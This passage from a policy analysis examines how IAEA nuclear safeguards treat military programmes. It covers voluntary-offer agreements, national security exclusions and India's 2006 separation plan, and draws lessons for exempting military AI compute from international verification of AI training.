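# Civil–military separation in nuclear safeguards as a precedent for state AI compute

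## How nuclear safeguards work and why state AI compute raises the same question

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material from declared uses to weapons. They apply in almost every country but treat military programmes unevenly. Five states with nuclear weapons choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and keep military ones closed to inspectors. Agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan cover only listed items. Nearly all other states have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and their agreements cover all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes.

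More recently, researchers have proposed similar checks on the specialised chips that train and run AI. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use these chips, so an agreement to monitor them would need a rule for the military share.

### Two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Liou's *Legally bound*, an article in the IAEA's bulletin, put their number at 186 in 2022.

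Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Article III requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, wherever they control them. It also bars every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply there. None of the three articles requires a nuclear-weapon state to open any of its own facilities to inspection.

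Under Article III, the only purpose of safeguards is to verify that nuclear energy is not diverted to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The ban therefore applies only to explosives, and other military uses, such as submarine propulsion, form a separate category.

### Why civilian material needs watching

Nuclear power and weapons programmes both use uranium and plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and far higher for a bomb, and the same kind of centrifuge can do both. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel as a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant can extract it from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or a warhead.

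Inspectors concentrate on these materials because acquiring weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. An agency that can account for the material can therefore learn a good deal about weapons without entering a weapons laboratory. But the agency has to know which material is supposed to be civilian, and someone has to decide that.

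### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA's template for agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), makes accounting the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance as complements. The state does the first round of bookkeeping. It sets up a national system that measures nuclear material, divides its facilities into "material balance areas", and reports stocks and movements for each. The IAEA then checks those books with measurements of its own. For each area and period it calculates

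material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock.

Suppose a hypothetical plant opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. Its books should show 210 kg. If inspectors measure 209.2 kg, then 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement is never exact, so the IAEA has to state the limits of accuracy alongside the figure. With an error of plus or minus 1 kg, the result is consistent with no diversion.

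Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, which is evidence that nobody opened a container or moved its contents. Inspectors also take samples of material for laboratory analysis and swipe surfaces for traces of undeclared processing. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

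Safeguards aim for the timely detection of the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes the agency's definition of this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. What counts as "timely" depends on how directly a material could be used in a bomb. *Introduction to International Safeguards* (U.S. Department of Energy) lists a detection goal of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in irradiated form, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

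These thresholds partly reflect the IAEA's budget. Moore notes that the Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium for its own purposes, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and he regards the agency as chronically underfunded. A state might therefore divert enough plutonium for a weapon while staying under the IAEA's threshold.

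Meeting the targets also depends on access. In July 2025, after military attacks on some of Iran's nuclear facilities, the IAEA (2025) sent Iran a letter reminding it of the agency's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. Nearly a year later, the agency still could not verify the uranium Iran had previously declared. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union noted with "grave concern" that the agency had drawn no conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities.

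A deeper weakness was that, until the 1990s, inspectors looked almost entirely at what states had declared. Iraq, an NPT party, ran a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites, and the Arms Control Association traces the reforms that followed to this "undeclared facilities" loophole. The main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement under which a state reports a wider range of nuclear activities and gives inspectors short-notice access to more places. Baker finds no known major failure of comprehensive safeguards where the protocol is also in force, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

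### Three kinds of agreement

The conclusions the IAEA can draw about a country depend on the type of safeguards agreement they have. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets out the scope and aims of each type, and the agency's findings for 2024, when it applied safeguards in 190 states, show how the conclusions differ.

| Agreement | States in 2024 | What it covers | What inspectors try to detect | Conclusion for 2024 |
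|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 182 | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | Diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | For 75 states, all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities; for 92, declared material did; for 15, no conclusion |
| Item-specific | 3 | Material, facilities and equipment that the agreement lists | Diversion or misuse of the listed items | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
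| Voluntary-offer | 5 | Facilities that the IAEA selects from the state's list | Withdrawal of material from safeguards at selected facilities, except as the agreement allows | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements provide |

Article III requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agreement covers all nuclear material that a state should declare, whether or not the state does so, which gives inspectors grounds to look for undeclared material. However, only states that also have an Additional Protocol in force can receive the strongest finding, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities.

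Item-specific agreements are older than the NPT. They often accompanied a sale, so if one country sold another a reactor, safeguards applied to that reactor and its fuel. Today they apply in three states that are not party to the treaty: Israel, Pakistan and India. India drew up its own division between civilian and military reactors in 2006. Item-specific agreements give the IAEA the right to inspect only the items they list, but they are stricter about those items than comprehensive agreements because they prohibit any military use, not only use in explosives.

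The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements, under which each state lists eligible civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The motive was partly commercial, because the nuclear industries of other countries feared that they alone would bear the burden of inspection. Inspectors at a selected facility in France or China can detect whether material has left safeguards improperly. They have no mandate to find out how much plutonium the country holds for weapons, and their annual conclusion does not cover it.

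In Morocco, seals, cameras and measurements can support the finding that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which the country received for the first time in 2024. The same tools can support a finding only about selected facilities in the United States. Better instruments would not remove this difference, because it comes from the narrower scope of safeguards in the United States.

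### AI compute and why researchers propose to monitor it

AI compute is the processing capacity that AI systems depend on. It consists of specialised chips and the data centres that house, power, cool and connect them. Developers use it for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over very large amounts of data. Training the largest models uses many thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question or analyse an image. State AI compute means the chips and data centres that a government owns, or commercial capacity reserved for its use. Examples include a defence ministry's own supercomputer and a block of a cloud company's chips under exclusive contract to an intelligence agency.

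Proposals for AI agreements often start with compute because it is the most physical part of the technology. Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it, whereas a large collection of specialised chips needs a building, a large power supply and cooling. Baker limits his analysis to training that needs very large numbers of these chips, where verification looks relatively tractable. He argues that on-chip mechanisms, combined with inspections for tampering, could reduce the main difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. That depends on preparation, especially on developing secure ways to check how a chip is used without exposing the data on it.

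*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, shows what inspectors might look for. It would let existing AI services continue but prohibit large-scale training, partly by limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange a lot of data quickly, so the limit would help separate permitted inference from prohibited training.

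Civilian and military AI use the same equipment, as civilian and military uranium programs do. The overlap is closer for AI in one respect, because a chip needs no step comparable to enrichment before it can be put to military use. The same processor can run a hospital's software and a targeting model on the same day.

### What a military exemption does to monitoring

Suppose an agreement requires advance approval for any training run above 10^26 operations but lets a state exclude its military chips. Those chips form an exempt pool, the part of the state's AI compute that inspectors do not see. Even perfect monitoring of the civilian data centres could show only that the inspected chips did not break the rule, which is similar to the conclusion for voluntary offers. The state could lawfully keep the exempt pool from inspectors, whereas Iraq had to hide its undeclared sites.

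How much the blind spot matters depends on its size. If the pool holds N chips and each sustains r useful operations per second, the time it needs to reach a threshold of C operations is

T = C / (N × r).

If r is assumed to be 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a pool of 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, and a pool of 100,000 would take about 29 days. Other parties might tolerate the smaller pool if they trusted the chip count, since they would have most of a year to notice the computation. If the size of the pool is secret, they cannot put a lower bound on T, and they learn little from the civilian inspections about what the state as a whole can do.

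The effect of exempting military compute also depends on what a rule regulates. One rule Baker gives as an example would require developers of large models for autonomous weapons to train them with certain safety measures. A military exemption would exclude most of the activity that rule is meant to cover.

### Three options for state AI compute

One option is to separate civilian from military compute. The state would assign each data centre or cluster to one side, open the civilian side to inspection and restrict movement between the two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* includes a physical version of this, a rule against placing AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities. Inspection and chip tracking would be much harder there because visits would carry a greater risk of leaking secrets. Separation protects the military side and makes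 the civilian side easier to verify, but other parties do not learn how much military compute the state has unless the state reports it.

A state could instead declare all of its compute, including military chips. It would not have to give inspectors equal access to every site. The draft treaty on superintelligence, for example, would allow more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Even declaring only the total would provide a figure for N. Such disclosure has a precedent, since according to Baker the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But each received the other's list in return, and a state with far more military compute than its rivals might see less to gain from an exchange.

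The remaining option is to exempt the military part, with no list and no total. Governments would probably find this easiest to agree to, because they would not have to reveal anything about their armed forces. But the state would also decide what counts as military, so a government could keep a training run from inspectors just by classifying the data centre as military.

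## The voluntary-offer agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states

The five nuclear-weapon states already control which of their nuclear facilities inspectors see. Their voluntary-offer agreements let them later withdraw a facility from inspection or move material out of it. The first two offers helped settle a dispute that had delayed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The pledges of December 1967

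In 1967 the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty required only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected. According to the introduction to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, on the website of the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, they expected inspections to interfere with commercial plant operations and feared that inspectors with access to buildings and records would compromise trade secrets. Their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would face neither problem. Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards for those states into the text, and by late 1967 the dispute was a serious obstacle to the treaty's acceptance.

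President Lyndon Johnson responded on 2 December 1967, in a speech marking 25 years since the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Two days later the British foreign secretary made a similar offer in the House of Commons. According to the bureau, the two pledges were instrumental in winning over the main industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance.

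The pledges dealt with fairness between industries, and the agreements that followed had the same purpose. Inspectors in Japan check that the country is keeping its promise not to build nuclear explosives, but the United States made no such promise and accepted no limits on how it uses its nuclear material. Inspections there were meant to show other countries that American plants could face the same demands as their own.

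The offers also raised a problem of cost. The nearly 50 governments on the IAEA committee that worked out the new safeguards in 1970 and 1971 realised that the United States and Britain would have as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting all the American and British facilities would therefore double the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at facilities that were of advanced design or mattered in international competition, and Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea. Some of the countries that had complained about unequal treatment thus accepted from the start that inspectors would visit only a fraction of the American and British sites.

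France, Russia and China gave other reasons for their agreements. Only the British and American preambles mention commercial disadvantage, according to the summary of all five in *核兵器国の保障措置*, a Japan Atomic Energy Agency handbook chapter on safeguards in nuclear-weapon states. France wanted to encourage more countries to accept safeguards, and Russia also wanted to help develop safeguards. China expressed support for the IAEA's objectives and for the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

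### How a facility comes under inspection

The United States alone decides which of its facilities are eligible for safeguards, and it begins by drawing up a list. When its agreement took effect on 9 December 1980, it gave the IAEA the names of more than 200 facilities. Some were commercial plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and others belonged to the Department of Energy. The treaty text, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), covers all nuclear material in all US facilities, "excluding only those facilities associated with activities with direct national security significance". The word "associated" makes this exclusion broad, so the government could leave out a power reactor that also produced tritium for warheads, even if its main product was electricity.

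The IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021) uses similar language, but Britain's list can include parts of facilities. If one building on a site is used for defence work, Britain can withhold it and offer the others.

Britain and the United States differ in which facilities must report to the IAEA. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sends the agency accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer, whether or not the agency inspects it, according to the ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. The ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* records 67 material balance areas, more than a thousand reports and about 500,000 lines of accounting data in a year. In the United States, a facility has to report only if the IAEA asks it to. Australia and others had wanted every eligible site to carry some of the burden, but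 the agency worried that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff. A protocol to the US agreement therefore lets the IAEA choose some facilities for records and reports alone, without routine inspections.

The IAEA then selects the facilities to inspect. The host government cannot make this choice, but in the United States the agency must avoid treating similar companies differently. JAEA lists three considerations in choosing facilities. The agency may have legal obligations to other countries concerning particular material. A facility may also be a good place to develop new inspection methods. And if a plant exports nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state, verifying a shipment before it leaves can cost less than verifying it on arrival.

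The NRC's *International Safeguards* (2012) describes what happens after an American facility is selected. The operator fills in a questionnaire about the plant's layout and the flow of material through it. The operator, the NRC and the IAEA negotiate a safeguards approach, which the IAEA records in a document called a facility attachment. Inspectors can then examine records, take measurements and samples, and service their own equipment. The voluntary-offer agreement requires them to follow the same procedures as at similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states.

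The British agreement also limits how much routine inspection a facility has to accept. For a reactor or a sealed store, the ceiling is one-sixth of a person-year per year. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, it is

maximum inspection effort = 30 × √E person-days per year,

where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium could therefore receive up to 600 person-days of inspection a year. The ceiling for such plants never falls below 1.5 person-years.

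Actual inspections can take far less effort. In France in 2024, the IAEA spent 61 person-days on 10 visits to a reprocessing plant, an enrichment plant and a fuel factory, according to figures Hiroshima Prefecture collected for its yearly survey of nuclear policy.

### Taking facilities and material back

The United States can remove a facility from its list at any time, as it "deems appropriate". If the IAEA has selected the facility, the government has to give advance notice stating the date of removal and the quantity and composition of the material inside, though it can omit this notice in exceptional circumstances. Safeguards on the material end at the time the United States specifies.

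The government can also withdraw material from a facility that stays on the list. It notifies the IAEA beforehand, but the agency cannot veto the withdrawal, and safeguards on the material stop when it leaves.

Suppose an American store selected for IAEA inspection holds 500 kg of plutonium, and the government gives notice that it will send 100 kg to a weapons plant. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kg per significant quantity, 100 kg is enough for about a dozen bombs. The store's books record the removal, inspectors measure the remaining 400 kg, and the accounts balance just as they would if the plutonium had gone to a civilian reactor. Inspectors have confirmed that the declared amount left the store, but they have no right to follow it.

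Britain formally has less freedom, because it can remove facilities or material from safeguards only for national security reasons and always with advance notice. According to the ONR's *Withdrawal from safeguards*, it also publishes its withdrawals each year, in a format the government first gave Parliament in July 2000.

The amounts withdrawn are small. The ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025* lists 26 notifications for depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment, totalling 408 kg. This uranium was part of shielding containers that defence sites borrowed while replacing spent radioactive sources. Defence sites also withdrew 5 grams of uranium in one withdrawal and less than a milligram of plutonium and uranium in two others, for uses such as calibrating instruments. They got these samples from civilian suppliers because no facility outside safeguards had material in suitable forms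 and quantities. The ONR's *Withdrawals for 2024* is similar, with 33 notifications covering 586 kg of depleted uranium and less than 20 milligrams of material containing plutonium. Britain withdrew no enriched uranium in either year.

These figures are good evidence that Britain did not use its withdrawal right to supply a weapons programme in 2024 or 2025. However, they come from Britain's own regulator and do not cover military material that was never under safeguards. The IAEA also could not publish a similar table for another state on its own initiative. The American and British agreements bar it from publishing what it learns through safeguards, apart from summaries of nuclear material that the state agrees to release.

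### Britain's agreement after Euratom

Britain's first voluntary-offer agreement was with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which runs its own inspections of civilian nuclear material. Because Britain was leaving Euratom, it needed a new agreement with the IAEA alone, which the two signed in June 2018. It replaced the old agreement at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020. A new Additional Protocol came into force the same day, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK Finalizes New Safeguards* (2021).

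As before, Britain lists facilities, the IAEA selects from the list, and Britain can make exclusions for national security. But Euratom no longer inspects British plants, which removes a layer of outside inspection. The ONR now supervises the operators' accounting. It carried out 20 inspections in 2025 and asked for improvements after two. The change has also caused discrepancies in the accounts, because domestic rules and the IAEA agreement require different report formats and errors appear when one is converted into the other. The ONR is still helping the agency understand these discrepancies.

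France is still in Euratom, which inspects all French facilities that hold civilian nuclear material. The number of French plants the IAEA selects therefore understates the outside scrutiny of the country's civilian sector.

### The five offers compared

The IAEA's newest state-by-state figures are for 2024, and Hiroshima Prefecture reproduces them. JAEA describes what each state offers and notes that all five can remove a facility from their offer by giving notice. The last column covers "complementary access", the short-notice visits that an Additional Protocol can allow.

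| State | What it offers | Facilities selected in 2024 | Right to take back | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All civilian facilities, except any associated with activities of direct national security significance | 1 store | Any facility or material, normally with advance notice | Yes, with a national security exclusion |
| United Kingdom | All civilian facilities or parts of them, apart from national security exclusions | 1 enrichment plant, 2 stores | For national security reasons, with advance notice | Yes, but limited |
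| France | Material that France designates in civilian facilities | 1 fuel factory, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Can remove facilities by notice | Yes, but limited |
| Russia | A narrower list of peaceful facilities | 1 store | Can remove facilities by notice | No |
| China | A narrower list of civilian facilities | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | Can remove facilities by notice | No |

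The total is ten facilities. In the same year the IAEA carried out verification at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide. For 2025 the ONR reports four selected facilities at two British sites and 31 IAEA inspections there, about 1 percent of the nearly 3,000 field verifications the IAEA made in 191 states that year.

A broad offer does not necessarily lead to many inspections. The United States makes one of the two widest offers and had one selected facility, while China offers less and had two. The IAEA selects from the facilities a state lists, according to its own budget and priorities.

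### The national security exclusion and managed access

The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force on 6 January 2009. Under it, the government declares uranium mining, the manufacture of certain equipment and civilian research on the nuclear fuel cycle. IAEA inspectors can then ask for complementary access to check a declaration or resolve an inconsistency.

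The American text of the protocol differs from the IAEA's model mainly in the national security exclusion in Article 1.b. Congress explained in 2006, in the U.S. Code's *Findings* on the protocol, that under this exclusion the United States will neither declare nor allow inspection of locations, information or activities of direct national security significance. The IAEA therefore gets no list of what the government has excluded and cannot work out how much of the American nuclear sector its information covers.

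Managed access, in Article 1.c, applies once the government has agreed to a visit. The NRC explains that the government may conceal sensitive equipment or information or exclude it from the inspection, but the operator must make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data another way. For example, if inspectors want to confirm that a workshop makes the parts it has declared, staff could cover a machine whose design is secret and let the inspectors examine the finished parts instead. An NRC employee accompanies inspectors at facilities the commission licenses.

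Under managed access, inspectors know that the site exists and can report if the alternative evidence is inadequate. Under the exclusion, they may not know there is anything to ask about. At a data centre, managed access might mean covering screens while inspectors count the chips, whereas an exclusion would leave the whole building out of the count.

According to JAEA, the United States is the only one of the five that explicitly states both of these rights in its protocol. It also accepts more intrusive access than the others. The American and British protocols allow inspectors to take environmental samples, including over a wide area. France does not accept wide-area sampling, and the Russian and Chinese protocols have no provision for complementary access. An explicit exclusion may have made it easier for the United States to accept broad access everywhere else.

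The British protocol also limits declarations by requiring Britain to report fuel-cycle research only if the work is for a non-nuclear-weapon state, in cooperation with one or otherwise relevant to one (UK government, 2018). These reports could help the IAEA notice foreign assistance to a secret weapons programme in another country, but they are of little use for assessing Britain's own weapons programme.

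### What the IAEA's yearly conclusion covers

For 2024, the IAEA found no sign that any of the five states had withdrawn material from safeguards without declaring it. It concluded that the safeguarded material in "selected facilities" either was still in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements".

The conclusion covers only ten of the hundreds of facilities that the five states have listed, and it does not cover sites or material that they have not declared.

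In the example of the American store, the second half of the conclusion would allow the IAEA to truthfully reach the same conclusion after 100 kg of plutonium had gone to a weapons plant, because the United States had given notice. A reader would not learn how much material had left or where it went.

The agency has sometimes been more specific. For 2022 it added that there had been no withdrawals from selected facilities in France, Russia or Britain, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024*. It gave no such assurance for China or the United States, so there may have been lawful withdrawals there. Any British withdrawals that year must have come from listed facilities that the IAEA had not selected.

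The IAEA can still detect some violations. Its measurements and seals could reveal that an operator had removed plutonium from a selected store without notice and falsified the books. But a government that wanted the plutonium for weapons would have little reason to take it secretly when it could withdraw it legally.

### The charge that the inspections are symbolic

The inspections are arguably symbolic. They reach ten sites, and the number and types of facilities selected in each state were the same in 2022 and 2024. The inspected states can also lawfully do what safeguards elsewhere exist to detect. Many non-nuclear-weapon states object to this unequal treatment. In a 2025 paper submitted to a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on the five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards.

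The American inspections no longer do much for commercial fairness either, because American reactor operators usually don't have to accommodate IAEA inspectors, whereas Japanese operators still do. The inspections did more for fairness at first. In 1981 the IAEA selected two power reactors and a fuel factory, and until 1988 it rotated to different plants about every two years. By the end of 1984 it had chosen every commercial factory that made fuel for American power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting alone. But the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2020) reports that the IAEA had inspected only twelve licensed facilities since 1980, out of more than 250 that had been on the list of eligible facilities. In 2012 the only site under inspection was a Department of Energy vault at Savannah River in South Carolina. The only American facility selected in 2024 was also a storage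 facility.

Defenders of the system can reply that the offers served their main purpose before the inspections began, by helping to bring Japan, West Germany and others into the treaty. The evidence for this comes largely from the American government, which benefits from this account. But Japan and West Germany praised the offers publicly at the time, and both supported the Australian plan for fewer inspections. That suggests they cared more about the commitment than about the number of inspections. This argument explains why the offers were worth making, but gives less reason to be satisfied with ten facilities now.

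The IAEA has also gained practical experience from the inspections. In August 1983 inspectors began work at a new centrifuge enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. Until the project ended in 1985, they could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. This let them practise at a type of plant where secrecy and the risk of diversion are serious concerns. China's selected reactor, a high-temperature gas-cooled design at Rongcheng, offers a similar opportunity with a newer technology. Inspectors can apply these lessons in countries where a diversion would break the treaty. They probably learn much less from inspecting a store where little changes from year to year.

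Governments have since also used voluntary offers to show that they have finished with some of their military material. In 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would place material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. It then did so with highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes the initiative as a way to demonstrate that dismantlement was irreversible. But the voluntary-offer agreement lets the United States withdraw material, so inspections can show that the material is still in place but cannot guarantee that it will stay there.

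Britain plans something similar for its civilian plutonium. The government and the IAEA have agreed that the agency will start inspecting another store at Sellafield, in north-west England, when a plant for treating and repackaging the plutonium starts operating in 2028. The aim is to keep the present stock under safeguards as it moves between buildings. Britain could still withdraw it for national security reasons, but would have to notify the IAEA first. If the ONR keeps to its current practice, it would also list the withdrawal in its next annual table.

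## India's 2006 separation plan

In 2006 India divided its nuclear programme into civilian and military parts so that it could buy uranium and reactors from abroad. India has nuclear weapons but never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its first test, in 1974, came too late for India to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Like the five states with voluntary-offer agreements, India decides which of its facilities to open to inspectors, but it has much less freedom than they do to withdraw a facility from inspection.

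### The bargain

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test partly with help from Canada, which had supplied the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States, which had supplied the heavy water that let the reactor run on natural uranium. After the test, India lost most of its access to nuclear trade, according to World Politics Review's *India's Latest IAEA Deal Too Little, Too Late to Undo NPT Damage*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules, later made the exclusion more formal. Since 1992, its guidelines have required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, according to *Atoms for War* (Tellis 2006). India could not meet this requirement and keep its weapons programme.

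By 2005 India was running short of nuclear fuel. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues estimated in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006) that its reactors and weapons programme needed about 475 tonnes of domestic uranium a year, while its mines produced less than 300. Old stockpiles covered the gap but would run out by 2007.

On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a deal under which the United States would try to change its own laws and the suppliers' rules to allow nuclear trade with India. India would separate its civilian and military facilities, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA, place them under safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol. Carlson (2015) recalls in *Nonproliferation Benefits of India Deal Remain Elusive* that Singh said India was ready to take on the same responsibilities as leading nuclear countries "such as the United States".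 In effect, India was asking for the same treatment as the five nuclear-weapon states.

The deal did not limit India's weapons production. Both governments agreed that its purpose "was not to constrain India's strategic programme", according to the Indian Ministry of External Affairs document that contains the separation plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*. The Additional Protocol would apply only to civilian facilities, so inspectors would not gain the right to look for undeclared activities across the country. The Bush administration had asked India to put all its electricity-producing reactors under safeguards or stop making material for weapons, but India refused, according to a 2008 Carnegie Endowment commentary.

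India presented its separation plan in March 2006 and added details in May. The IAEA's governing board approved a safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008, and later that year the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India a one-time waiver from its rule on full safeguards (Ahmed, *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism*, 2017). Both bodies traditionally decide by consensus, and Dhanapala and Kimball (2008) had urged their members to use this to block or change the arrangement. The waiver allowed India to import fuel and reactors while keeping an uninspected weapons programme.

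### How India drew the line

India had an unusual problem in separating civil from military facilities because its weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power. The plan describes the military part as "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme", and many facilities had served both purposes or could do so. The choice of which facilities to classify as civilian was "solely an Indian determination", and India said it would weigh each facility's nature, activities and location, and the security significance of its materials.

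India ruled out grid connection as a criterion for classifying a reactor as civilian, arguing that any power reactor needs to be connected to the grid to run smoothly and be economically viable. A reactor on the military list could therefore supply electricity to the public.

The plan dealt with each part of the nuclear industry separately. The Congressional Research Service lists the main exclusions.

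| Type of facility | Civilian side | Outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal power reactors (the ordinary type, which use slowed neutrons) | 14, in phases up to 2014 | 8 heavy-water reactors |
| Breeder reactors | Future ones, if India classifies them as civilian | The test reactor and the prototype at Kalpakkam |
| Research reactors | Fuel core of the Apsara reactor; CIRUS to close in 2010 | Dhruva, which makes plutonium for weapons |
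| Fuel production and enrichment | Some plants at the Nuclear Fuel Complex | Other fuel plants and all enrichment |
| Spent fuel | Two storage pools, and the Tarapur reprocessing plant during certain runs | Other reprocessing plants |
| Heavy-water production | Three plants, which India calls civilian but does not offer for safeguards | The remaining plants |

India offered to place 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors under safeguards, counting those under construction. This would raise the safeguarded share of its thermal reactor capacity from 19 percent to 65 percent by 2014. India asked other countries to consider capacity as well as the number of reactors, because the reactors it had designed itself were small and some of them would stay outside safeguards.

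These figures overstate what the plan changed. Four of the 14 reactors were already under safeguards, and two more were Russian reactors at Kudankulam that would come under safeguards anyway. The net gain was eight reactors, as the Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* points out. The effect on capacity follows from the list of reactors that Mian and colleagues compiled:

- The 22 reactors together would have a capacity of 6,730 megawatts.
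- The four reactors already under safeguards and the two Russian ones account for 2,620 megawatts, or 39 percent.
- The eight newly offered reactors add 1,760 megawatts, which brings the total to 65 percent.

The plan therefore raised coverage in 2014 from 39 percent to 65 percent. The rest of the increase came from the Russian reactors, which were much larger than the Indian ones.

India would open two of the eight reactors to inspectors in 2010, two in 2012, two in 2014, and the other two when they started up. Mian and colleagues estimated that, under this schedule, the six already operating would produce about 4,300 kg of plutonium before inspections began. The deal also left India free to use the 11.5 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel that its unsafeguarded reactors had already discharged. Mian and colleagues still expected the plan to cut yearly production of unsafeguarded plutonium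 by about a third, from roughly 2,000 kg in 2007 to 1,250 kg after 2014.

India promised to put all "future civilian thermal power reactors and civilian breeder reactors" under safeguards, but it kept the sole right to decide which reactors are civilian. Other countries therefore know that any reactor India designates as civilian will be inspected, but they cannot require India to designate any particular number.

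### The hub rule

India would put a facility on the civilian list only if the facility would no longer do work of strategic significance after separation and India judged that inspections there would not harm national security. A facility that met both conditions was still excluded if it was "located in a larger hub of strategic significance".

This rule applies to sites like Kalpakkam, on the coast near Chennai, which has two heavy-water power reactors, a reprocessing plant and both breeder reactors. India kept the whole complex outside safeguards. The rule has a practical basis, because inspectors who regularly visit a power reactor can see the traffic, security arrangements and staff of the military plant next door, and the host government has to escort them past it.

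But the rule also lets India keep a civilian facility closed to inspectors by building it in a hub where sensitive work is done. The plan doesn't limit how large a hub can be or how far a facility can be from the sensitive work. Britain's option to withhold a single building is narrower.

Tarapur, north of Mumbai, suggests that civilian reactors can be inspected even when reactors on the military side are nearby. Its two American-built reactors were under safeguards before the deal and remained so, while India assigned two larger reactors at the same site to the military side. If inspectors can work at one pair without exposing the other, a similar arrangement might be possible at other mixed sites, though Kalpakkam's breeders and reprocessing plant are more sensitive than a second pair of power reactors.

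### The India-specific safeguards agreement

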